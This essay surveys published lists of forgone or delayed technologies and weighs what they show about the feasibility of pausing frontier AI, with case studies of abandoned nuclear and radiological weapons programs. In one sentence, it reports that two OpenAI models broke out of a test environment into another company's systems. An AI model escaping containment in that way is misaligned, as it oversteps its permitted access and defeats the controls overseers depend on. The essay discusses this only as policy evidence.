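# Lists of forgone technologies and what they show about pausing AI

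## What is a forgone technology, and why does it matter to the argument about pausing AI?

Early in the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each looked into radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive dust over an area without a nuclear explosion, and then gave them up. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas mentions this in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that governments, firms and scientists could have pursued but did not.

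A technology of this kind is called a forgone technology. Several writers have compiled lists of them, including Maas and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Some people want to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time, because they fear that developers will lose control of it. A common objection is that nobody can stop a technology this useful. The compilers use their lists to reply that people have turned down promising technologies before and could do so again.

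### The terms

"Forgone" is the broadest term, covering anything that someone could plausibly have developed or used but did not. "Plausibly" excludes machines that nobody knew how to make. An abandoned technology is one on which work or use began and then stopped, such as the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, which treaties ended. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was only ever a plan, so it counts as forgone but not abandoned. A delayed technology arrived later than it could have. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. A restricted technology, such as nuclear power in the United States, is in use under rules that keep it smaller, slower or rarer than it would otherwise be.

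These words describe what happened without explaining why. Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy something, either temporarily or permanently, but many delays involve no decision at all. The flying shuttle, for example, apparently came late because nobody had thought of it. According to Maas, English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so their restraint was rather accidental. Maas uses "restraint" only for decisions to hold back indefinitely. That is too narrow for the AI debate, where most proposals include an end date or a set of conditions.

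It also matters whether people hold back from researching a technology, developing it or using it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several still build and improve them. Scientists can also decline to do the research, which leaves nothing to misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A ban on building such systems would have covered that prototype, but a ban on releasing them would not have.

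### Joy's "relinquishment" and the claim that technology is inevitable

The argument goes back to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy considered a group of coming technologies, including AI, and judged that no shield against them would work. The remaining option was what Joy called "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Joy already relied on the precedent of arms control for nuclear and biological weapons. Maas, who retells the essay in Verfassungsblog, thinks its picture of the risks is dated, but the question of whether anyone could carry out a relinquishment is still relevant.

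People who think the answer is no usually hold some version of the inevitability claim, that any technology that is possible and useful enough will get built, whatever people decide. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the strongest recent statement of this claim. Its writers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. The founders compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way. They expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of what anyone chooses now.

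The essay supports this claim in two ways, the first of which is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were the exceptions that need explaining. The essay also gives a modern example, estimating that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

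The other support is convergence between isolated civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution and that societies tend to find it.

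Neither support fully addresses whether people can hold back a technology. Bell and Gray both wanted a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their case suggests that the world would have had telephones without Bell, which is a much weaker claim than that it would have had them even if every government had objected. Both supports also draw only on technologies that somebody invented, so they cannot include any that everyone left alone.

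The essay is stronger on control. It grants that Americans nearly ended nuclear power, but says this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do about the same job for nearly the same price. In its view, the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. It also cites Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers evaded by carrying the designs abroad, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. It accepts that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but discounts it because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about a generation.

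The remaining, narrower claim is that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Proponents of this claim put AI in that class because it could raise productivity almost everywhere, so a nation that declined it would fall behind the rest.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. On energy, he points out that governments and investors funded renewables for years before they could compete with fossil fuels, as they now can. His main objection is that the inevitability claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology that arrived must have been decisive and any that didn't must not have been.

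That criticism seems about half right. It applies to the "same technologies, same order" version, because a defender can always say that a missing technology needs another century. But the narrower version could be disproved by a technology that the actors able to build it turned down, even though, judged by what people knew at the time, it had large, fast benefits and no good substitute. One clear example would seriously weaken the Mechanize position, and is what to look for on any list of forgone technologies.

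Two other replies dispute the premises. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic pressure only encourages people to build machines that benefit their makers. On that view, there is no economic incentive to build a superintelligence that would probably destroy everyone, including its maker. Grace acknowledges that this only deters builders who believe the danger is real. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay leaves out the chance that humanity becomes better at acting as one agent. If that happens, its poor record of coordination would be a weak guide to the future.

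Barnett and colleagues concede in the Mechanize essay that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible, and rule out only forgoing it entirely. A pause is a delay, so a reader could accept their claim in full and still campaign for one. They do oppose delay, but on the separate ground that it would hold back medical cures and a great deal of wealth. That is an argument about whether a pause is desirable, not whether it is feasible. Grace complains that people who worry about AI have a related habit of treating a stall that cannot last forever as if it were worth nothing.

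### Three arguments that use the same cases

Writers who cite forgone technologies tend to conflate the questions of whether people can forgo a technology, how often they do, and by what means. The same case can be good evidence on one of these questions and nearly worthless on another.

Grace uses her examples mainly as an existence proof, arguing that restraint is possible because it has happened. Under the heading "Restraint is not radical", she disputes the belief that slowing a technology would be futile and extreme. A handful of examples is enough to undermine that belief. Even one would do, if the documents are good enough to establish that somebody could have built the technology, had reason to want it and decided against it. It makes no difference that the compiler went looking for such cases. But if the technology was worth little to whoever gave it up, Barnett and colleagues can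 dismiss the example as they do nuclear power. Motives are also hard to recover. Maas warns that some apparent restraint came from a belief that the technology would not work or would cost too much, and some from bureaucratic infighting.

Even a perfect existence proof shows only that restraint is possible. To argue that it is likely, we need a base rate showing that restraint happens often. A list of examples can't give us that rate unless we also know the full set of comparable technologies, both forgone and built. Forty forgone technologies are half of a set of eighty but two percent of a set of two thousand. Grace's remark that the world "barely pursues any technologies" is true if the set includes every pointless gadget, and she sensibly goes on to a shorter list of valuable ones. Sometimes the set is easier to define. Maas puts the number of nuclear weapons programs that states undertook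 or considered at roughly 31 to 38, and most of them ended without a bomb, which gives a real base rate for one kind of weapon.

Selection bias, the error that comes from choosing cases in a way linked to the result under study, threatens the base rate. Someone who sets out to collect examples of restraint will find them, even if restraint is rare. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that ordinary memory is biased the other way, because everyone remembers the weapons that were built, while the unbuilt ones end up in footnotes and some left no public trace. This is plausible and supports the view that people underestimate how common restraint is, but it doesn't establish how common it is. A fair count would also have to include failed attempts at restraint, such as the British machinery ban.

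The lesson about means, the most practical of the three, is that measures that worked in the past may work now. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to keep nuclear research unpublished so that it would not help Germany. Grace suggests something similar for AI, with journals that verify a result and record who got there first but withhold the details. Maas lists other possible measures, including changing how policymakers think about AI and steering investment away from the hardware it depends on. An argument of this kind has to show that the measure caused the restraint and that the conditions that made it work are present again.

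The obvious threat here is rivalry, in which an actor that holds back loses ground to one that does not. A method that worked when no strong competitor was ready to build may fail when one is. Past cases where one actor held back alone often involved a distant, uncertain payoff with nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge, or public aversion. Maas concedes that these features are weaker or missing in AI, and he concludes that the history offers no blueprint.

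### What people mean by an AI pause in 2026

An AI pause is a halt, for a fixed or indefinite period, to the development of more capable frontier AI systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The proposals of 2026 vary much more widely.

The strictest option is a permanent, worldwide prohibition. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the US government would also work to prevent abroad. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled three weeks later defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill's pause would end once a new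 Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Other proposals have no fixed length and end when certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. A joint statement from civil society groups on September 29, 2026 is broader (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). Its signatories want governments everywhere to immediately stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI until five conditions are met, including independent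 certification with working shutdown mechanisms and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control. The ban could make the pause permanent for some systems.

In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. 1,224 employees had signed by the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording played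 down the danger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed that letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and asks instead for a pace slow enough to steer. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that this would mean a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

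Different proposals to "pause" AI need different precedents. A permanent ban on superintelligence needs cases where people gave up something valuable for good, and it is the only proposal that would fail if the Mechanize essay is correct. A moratorium with conditions needs only cases where people chose a long delay. Amodei's waiting period needs a much weaker precedent, since regulators already make drug companies wait far longer than 90 days.

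## What is on the lists, and who compiled them?

The earliest list is in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay of August 2022, written for a series on longtermism, the view that decisions today should give great weight to the far future. Longtermists had paid little attention to preventing advanced AI altogether, often because they thought competition between companies and states made prevention hopeless. Maas wanted legal scholars to consider the option anyway, so he collected promising technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time expected them to come. A technology qualifies whether people feared it, couldn't afford it or didn't think of it.

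### Maas's sixteen entries and his longer table

The essay in Verfassungsblog has sixteen numbered entries, some of which cover several cases. Six are long delays, including the flying shuttle, the sawmills and electric cars. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but soon lost it because buyers saw combustion engines as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. Early hardware and funding favored programs that follow explicit symbolic rules, which may have delayed neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, by decades. The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls this kind of accident a "hardware lottery".

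The other ten entries are technologies that people deliberately left alone or gave up. Most are weapons. The rest include Project Westford, an American scheme to secure radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit, and OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network. They also include French hovertrains, which rode on a cushion of air, and the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop "machines that think".

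Maas also kept a much longer working table, which he said in forum comments held about 160 candidate cases. They include restraint chosen by one actor alone, coordinated among several actors, or imposed by outsiders. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The second rating is a good idea, but the later compilers did not use it. Maas called the ratings subjective and said that many of the cases needed much more analysis, so the 160 are leads and cannot be cited as a count of technologies that humanity turned down.

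### Grace's stricter rule

Four months later, Grace published a list of technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, and whose research or uptake looked drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. The flying shuttle would not qualify, since nobody had such concerns about it. Her purpose was also different, since she was writing for people who already feared AI but had ruled out slowing it down.

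Her list has ten entries, plus an eleventh for the many more that probably exist. It includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), human cloning, new recreational drugs and "huge amounts of medical research". One entry is based on a survey she had recently run, where ethics review and European privacy rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the work. The tenth entry covers fields that scientists find too embarrassing to be associated with. She admits that an outsider can hardly tell which of these ideas are unfairly shunned and which are hopeless.

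Grace lists technologies whose progress is slower than it could be, whether or not anyone stopped them. Her list includes fracking and genetically modified food, which are both large industries. Anyone who cites it as a list of things humanity gave up has misread it, though the mistake is understandable because the list also includes cloning and biological weapons.

She hedges several entries. After nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons, she adds that perhaps these just aren't useful, which would disqualify them under her first condition. In a note, she credits Maas's spreadsheet and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for some of the inspiration.

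### AI Impacts and "resisted technological temptations"

Grace's organization, AI Impacts, then tried to compile a more careful list. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The value has to go to whoever makes the decision, so a vaccine that would save a million lives but earn its maker nothing is not a temptation for the maker.

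The other half of the definition excludes cases where the harm would fall on the person deciding. If the head of an AI company stopped work for fear of being killed by the result, that would not count as a resisted temptation. The definition therefore leaves out the situation in Grace's own argument that nobody has an incentive to build a machine that destroys its maker. It covers the harder situations, where the builder expects to benefit while other people bear the risk, or doesn't believe in the risk at all. AI Impacts names both in its research question. This seems like the right test for AI, since the companies building it mostly expect to benefit.

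The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work. They then pick a promising one and answer a fixed set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. The guide containing the questions was still "forthcoming" when they last edited the project page in October 2023.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For each one, it gives an estimate of the value at stake, the period of restraint and a short explanation. It lists eleven more cases as "plausible" but uninvestigated, including airships, nanotechnology, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Another of the eleven is dietary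 restrictions "in most (all?) human cultures", which is a very broad use of the word "technology".

A separate heading covers three cases where somebody apparently failed to pursue their own interests for some other reason: the "AI winters", when funding for AI research collapsed; the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War; and Excalibur, an American plan for a space-based laser weapon. AI Impacts had not investigated these either. That leaves only three of the seventeen entries with research behind them, and those three are better evidence than anything else on the lists.

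### How the lists reached a wider public

The argument had already appeared in March 2023 in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked for a six-month pause and collected more than 31,000 signatures. It states that society "has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". A footnote names four of these: human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children will inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible) and eugenics. The letter doesn't date the pauses, identify who paused what, or give a rule for choosing the examples. Eugenics is an awkward precedent for pausing AI, because many countries had eugenics movements for decades, and people abandoned the idea only after it had done enormous harm and the crimes of the Nazis had discredited it.

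Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses a similar list in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that governments can limit AI because they have already limited eugenics, genetic engineering of people, weapons in space, nuclear technology, other weapons of mass destruction and processes that damage the environment. These categories are broad, and governments have broken some of the limits many times.

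A more useful example is in a footnote to the same essay, where Aguirre writes that militaries have probably been able to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers and have not done so. They chose this themselves, without anyone stopping them, and Aguirre concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing something they strongly want. Under the proposal in the main text, the United States and China would therefore each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence. An international agreement would come afterwards, to assure each that the other was keeping its word.

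In July 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Guardian that technology comes from deliberate choices and that people have shaped the forces behind it before. The opening, which Lovely reprinted in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes an opposing view from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Lovely also quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress and compares that progress to a ratchet that only turns one way. Lovely's argument works against someone who thinks invention is a law of nature, but it is less effective against Barnett and colleagues, who rest their narrower claim on the size of the economic and military advantage.

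A few weeks later the novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) published the least discriminating of the lists. It includes asbestos, thalidomide, leaded gasoline, genetically modified crops, Concorde and the plans for bases on the Moon. It starts with a fleet of battery-powered taxis that ran in London in 1897. The taxis broke down, had accidents, cost too much and were slower than horse-drawn cabs, so their owners scrapped them within two years. Electric cabs returned in 2019, after what Morrison calls a 122-year pause, but nobody had paused the technology. The product failed and then came back once the technology was better, as a believer in inevitability would expect. This is evidence against Morrison's thesis that people can stop a technology that already exists.

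The most candid of the popular lists is in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, also from 2025, by the blogger natezsharpe. It has five "existence proofs for restraint": the bans on biological weapons, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and on nuclear weapons in space, the pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s, and human cloning. The blogger includes the weaknesses of several cases. Biological weapons had no commercial value, and states had more effective weapons. Nuclear testing moved underground. The blogger also notes that many of the agreements date from 1963 to 1975, a period that may have been unusually good for cooperation, and that compliance with limits on AGI would probably be much harder to check than missile silos.

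natezsharpe brings up Tokugawa Japan too, as a warning that a country that holds back alone may just fall behind. Maas had counted the Tokugawa firearms ban as a successful delay. Both readings are fair. The ban lasted for centuries, and other countries did not stop developing guns in the meantime.

Aaron Thierry (2026), an ecologist who studies the climate movement at Cardiff University, posted a thread in September on the social network Bluesky about nine technologies that people had called unstoppable and that societies then stopped or "shrank down to a niche". Thierry uses many of them to answer slogans. Thierry responds to "if we don't, our rivals will" by pointing out that nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and that China and other major powers agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers. The example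 against "the money is too big to stop" is the American supersonic airliner, which lost its funding in 1971. The examples against "it's already everywhere" are leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer.

This is the best built of the popular lists, because each case answers an objection that people really make. The conclusion is milder than the opening. Thierry grants that some version of AI may be here to stay and argues that people can still decide how fast it spreads and what it is used for. Drivers kept their cars when lead was removed from petrol, so that case is a good precedent for regulating AI but gives little evidence about whether anyone could halt it.

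### Which cases keep coming back

The table shows the cases that appear on at least two of eight lists. The first column covers only the cases in Maas's essay, not the 160 candidates in the working table. Some rows combine related cases, such as Concorde and the American supersonic airliner.

| Case | Maas, Verfassungsblog | Grace | Future of Life Institute | AI Impacts | Aguirre | natezsharpe | Morrison | Thierry |
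|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | x | x | | x | x | x | | x |
| Human cloning | | x | x | | x | x | x | x |
| Biological weapons | x | x | | x | x | x | | |
| Genetic modification of humans | | x | x | x | x | | | |
| Genetically modified crops | | x | | x | | | x | x |
| Space weapons | x | | | x | x | x | | |
| Gene-splicing experiments | | x | | | | x | | x |
| Nuclear power | | x | | x | | | | x |
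| Eugenics | | | x | | x | | x | |
| AI research | x | | | x | | | x | |
| Vaccine trials | | x | | x | | | | |
| Geoengineering | | x | | x | | | | |
| Fracking | | x | | x | | | | |
| Recreational drugs | | x | | x | | | | |
| Research on human subjects | | x | | x | | | | |
| Electric vehicles | x | | | | | | x | |
| Supersonic airliners | | | | | | | x | x |
| Leaded petrol | | | | | | | x | x |
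| CFCs | | | | x | | | | x |

Nuclear weapons and human cloning appear on the most lists, with six each. Those six appearances are not independent findings, because the compilers knew each other's work. Grace took ideas from Maas's spreadsheet and thanked both Maas and Aguirre in her acknowledgements. The list from AI Impacts, which she runs, shares ten of the nineteen rows with her own list. Aguirre co-founded the institute that published the pause letter. The blogger natezsharpe is a partial exception, having arrived at cloning and gene splicing before finding Grace's post and others like it during a final review. Those are probably the cases anyone would think of first.

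Maas's and Grace's published lists overlap surprisingly little. Only nuclear and biological weapons appear on both. Maas collected mostly military projects and forgotten machines, whereas Grace collected mostly things that regulators and ethics boards slow down today. They were answering slightly different questions, so a merged list would have no single rule for what belongs on it.

### Why the technologies stopped

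Sorting the cases by cause is more informative than counting them. The table below uses the compilers' own reasons, except for OGAS. Maas reports only that a committee "pulled the plug" on it, so the table uses the usual explanation, a turf fight between Soviet ministries.

| Main reason | Examples |
|---|---|
| Risk or ethics | Human cloning, gene-splicing experiments, geoengineering, vaccine challenge trials, leaded petrol |
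| Treaty | Weather control in war, blinding lasers, nuclear weapons in orbit, nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| Cost or other priorities | London's electric taxis, Moon bases, nuclear-powered aircraft (also risk), the Strategic Computing Initiative |
| Technical failure | AI research in the 1970s, which funders dropped when it fell short of its promises |
| Bureaucratic conflict | French hovertrains, delays to India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles, OGAS |
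| Oversight, in the sense that nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle |
| Taste, legal error or an earlier technical choice | American electric cars, English sawmills, neural networks |

The first two rows overlap, because states usually sign a treaty about a weapon out of fear of it. They are still worth separating, since a country that signs a treaty gets its rivals' promise to hold back too, while a country that bans cloning on ethical grounds gets no such promise and apparently doesn't need one.

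Grace's list falls almost entirely in the first two rows, as her rule requires, while Maas's is spread over the whole table. Maas gives danger or a treaty as a reason for only three of the sixteen entries in Verfassungsblog: exotic nuclear and space weapons, weather control, and nuclear-powered aircraft, though cost also mattered for the aircraft. He gives neither reason for any of the six delays. For several other entries, including Teller's bomb, radiological weapons and Project Westford, he records that the technology was dropped but not why. Maas himself writes that genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to explain "a few cases".

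The compilers also disagree about motives. Maas lists Excalibur, a well-documented American program of the 1980s, among the weapons that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts doesn't count it as a resisted temptation and puts it with the cases that had some other cause. Neither goes into detail. Since two sympathetic compilers disagree about why this program ended, it is probably impossible to establish the motives of an eighteenth-century sawmill investor.

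Maas uses cases like the hovertrain in an argument about AI safety because they show that a technology can be blocked for reasons other than being unworkable. He says people tend to assume that an unbuilt technology must have been unworkable. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the French hovertrain project, and DARPA ended Strategic Computing by moving the money to more immediate uses, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Each cause suggests a possible way to intervene. For example, steering hardware investment could help a different approach win the next hardware lottery, and Maas thinks lawyers could also try to change the interests of the institutions that compete over AI. He rules out some causes, such as a change of regime, as beyond the reach of law.

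Grace makes a related point with penicillin, which she keeps off her main list because nobody was trying to slow it down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans. She argues that if demand for a cure did not prompt a serious effort for eleven years, economic forces must be weaker than people think.

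These accidental cases count against the "same order" version of the inevitability claim. They are less clearly useful to someone who wants a pause, because nobody set out to delay neural networks, and a government couldn't deliberately reproduce a delay that came from investors misunderstanding the law for several centuries. People can move research money on purpose, but that worked on Strategic Computing because one agency was paying for the whole program.

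The flying shuttle, mechanical sawmills, electric cars, computer networks and neural networks all arrived eventually. Even Maas says the hardware lottery "was not a permanent lockin really". Hovertrains never caught on, but France has the TGV, which does the same job on ordinary rails. These cases are compatible with the concession by Barnett and colleagues that people can delay a transformative technology but not forgo it. A counterexample would have to come from the first two rows of the table.

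### What Maas and Grace do not claim

Maas and Grace make more modest claims than later writers. Maas says in Verfassungsblog that rejecting pessimism about AI restraint doesn't mean being highly optimistic. AI lacks the features that helped single actors hold back in the past, and many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. Maas is also unsure whether restraint is desirable, and recommends it as a backup strategy. Maas claims only that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected.

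Grace writes that she "could go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses yes. She uses her examples to show that the question deserves thought. She doubts that anyone can avoid AGI forever and allows that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she notes that regulation and public distaste often slow things down for much longer.

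In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, co-host Luca observed that many of the examples on Grace's list were good technologies that people had been too careful about, such as vaccines, and asked whether anyone had ever slowed down something that really was dangerous. Grace offered the gene-splicing moratorium of the 1970s, when scientists worried, among other things, about creating gut bacteria that could spread cancer. But she added that she didn't know how dangerous the experiments were.

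This means her list can't show that people hold back from the right things, though it is still evidence that they can hold back, since they evidently did. A campaigner for an AI pause would like to claim both. In the same conversation, Grace guessed that slowing a technology is much easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the following year.

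## Which weapons did states leave unbuilt or give up, and why?

Maas gave no reason why states dropped radiological weapons or Teller's giant bomb. Historians who have worked through the archives can often supply one. In many cases the armed forces already had a better weapon, or nobody could think of a good use for the new one. Governments seldom gave up a weapon because it horrified them, but the cases where they did are the most useful to anyone arguing for an AI pause.

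### Nuclear weapons programs

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. About half started a program (one summary of the paper gives 17, another 16), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, gives a range of up to 38 countries, presumably because some scholars count vaguer signs of interest.

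"Dropping" a program could therefore mean shelving a feasibility study or taking apart finished bombs. Sweden's case lies in between. Before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, its defense researchers worked on bomb designs for more than a decade, and the government considered making plutonium in its own reactors. According to Bunk, a website on American history, South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more nations had the potential and the incentive to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

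Many of the countries that stopped their nuclear programs could rely on an ally's bombs. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, coded each potential nuclear state for the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it got from allies. In their theory, a powerful ally makes a bomb less necessary but also safer to build, because it discourages enemies from attacking before the bomb is finished. A weak country without allies can do little to prevent such an attack. An ally that wants to stop a program therefore does best to offer protection and threaten to withdraw it if the program continues.

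South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn an army division from the country. American officials then warned that the bomb would end the alliance, and in 1976 Park's government canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

Civilian reactors provide expertise and material that can help a country build a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that they also make a parallel weapons program easier for outsiders to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. These restraints exist largely because governments worried about the link between nuclear power and weapons from the beginning and made policies to deal with it. On this account, the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb helped prevent that from happening.

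Some pressure was military. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled the rest of the Iraqi program after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq appears in any count of countries that ended a program, even though Saddam Hussein did not give his up voluntarily.

Cost and domestic politics mattered more in the countries that nobody forced to forgo nuclear weapons. Swedish commanders came to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks, and the governing Social Democrats were split over whether to build one. Argentina and Brazil had pursued rival nuclear programs under military rule. After civilians took over in the 1980s, they opened their facilities to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. In South Africa, F. W. de Klerk came to power as Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and he wanted to end his country's isolation. Some observers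 suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black successor.

Most of these decisions have held. The clearest failure is North Korea, which froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States but tested a bomb in 2006. Ukraine's deal failed in a different way. Along with Belarus and Kazakhstan, Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on its soil, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. In return, it got economic help and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, which probably discouraged other states from making the same trade.

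These programs are the best evidence on the lists against Barnett and colleagues, who chose nuclear weapons as their example of a technology with no substitute. Some governments that could have built the bomb chose not to, but those under American protection had the American bomb as a substitute. South Africa had no such protector and is closer to a real counterexample, though by 1989 the threat it had armed itself against was fading.

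### Radiological weapons

The idea of scattering radioactive dust over an enemy is older than the atomic bomb. In May 1941 an American government committee named three military uses for nuclear fission and put radioactive material dropped from airplanes first, ahead of submarine engines and bombs. The same month, Robert Heinlein published a science fiction story about such a weapon.

Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter compared the American and Soviet programs in an *International Security* study, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) summarizes. *Death Dust*, a later book by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, adds Britain, Egypt and Iraq, so there were at least two more programs than Maas lists. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq tested devices, but none of the five countries ever deployed the weapon. Britain began looking into the subject in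 1940 and never went much beyond research. The evidence on Egypt is shaky because it relies heavily on Israeli claims and on Otto Joklik, a self-described arms merchant who described a project to make radiological artillery shells and was probably working for Israeli intelligence.

Radiological weapons were harder to make than science fiction suggested. For military use, the material has to emit strong gamma rays and have a half-life between several weeks and about a year. Shorter-lived material decays before an army can use it, while longer-lived material gives off its radiation more slowly and contaminates the ground for years. The Americans settled on tantalum-182, which has a half-life of nearly four months, but they had no dedicated facilities to make it because plutonium for nuclear bombs had priority.

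The American scientists who wanted the weapon persuaded some military technicians but never won over the armed services, Congress or the White House. They couldn't cite a Soviet threat to make their case because American intelligence didn't know how large the Soviet program was. According to Potter and colleagues, the project then lost the competition for money to chemical weapons, which the Army already had, and to the fast-growing nuclear arsenal.

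Soviet work on radiological weapons began in 1947, partly in response to information about American interest, and continued for about a decade. Unlike the American program, it had support from senior officials. In Kaplan's interview *Death Dust*, Meyer, Bidgood and Potter say that these officials were gone by 1958 and that the program faded with them. Competition from chemical and nuclear weapons and the end of the American effort also weakened it. Health and safety also mattered, but less. In Britain, even supporters admitted that radiological weapons compared badly with chemical ones, and interest had practically ended by 1952, the year of the first British atomic test.

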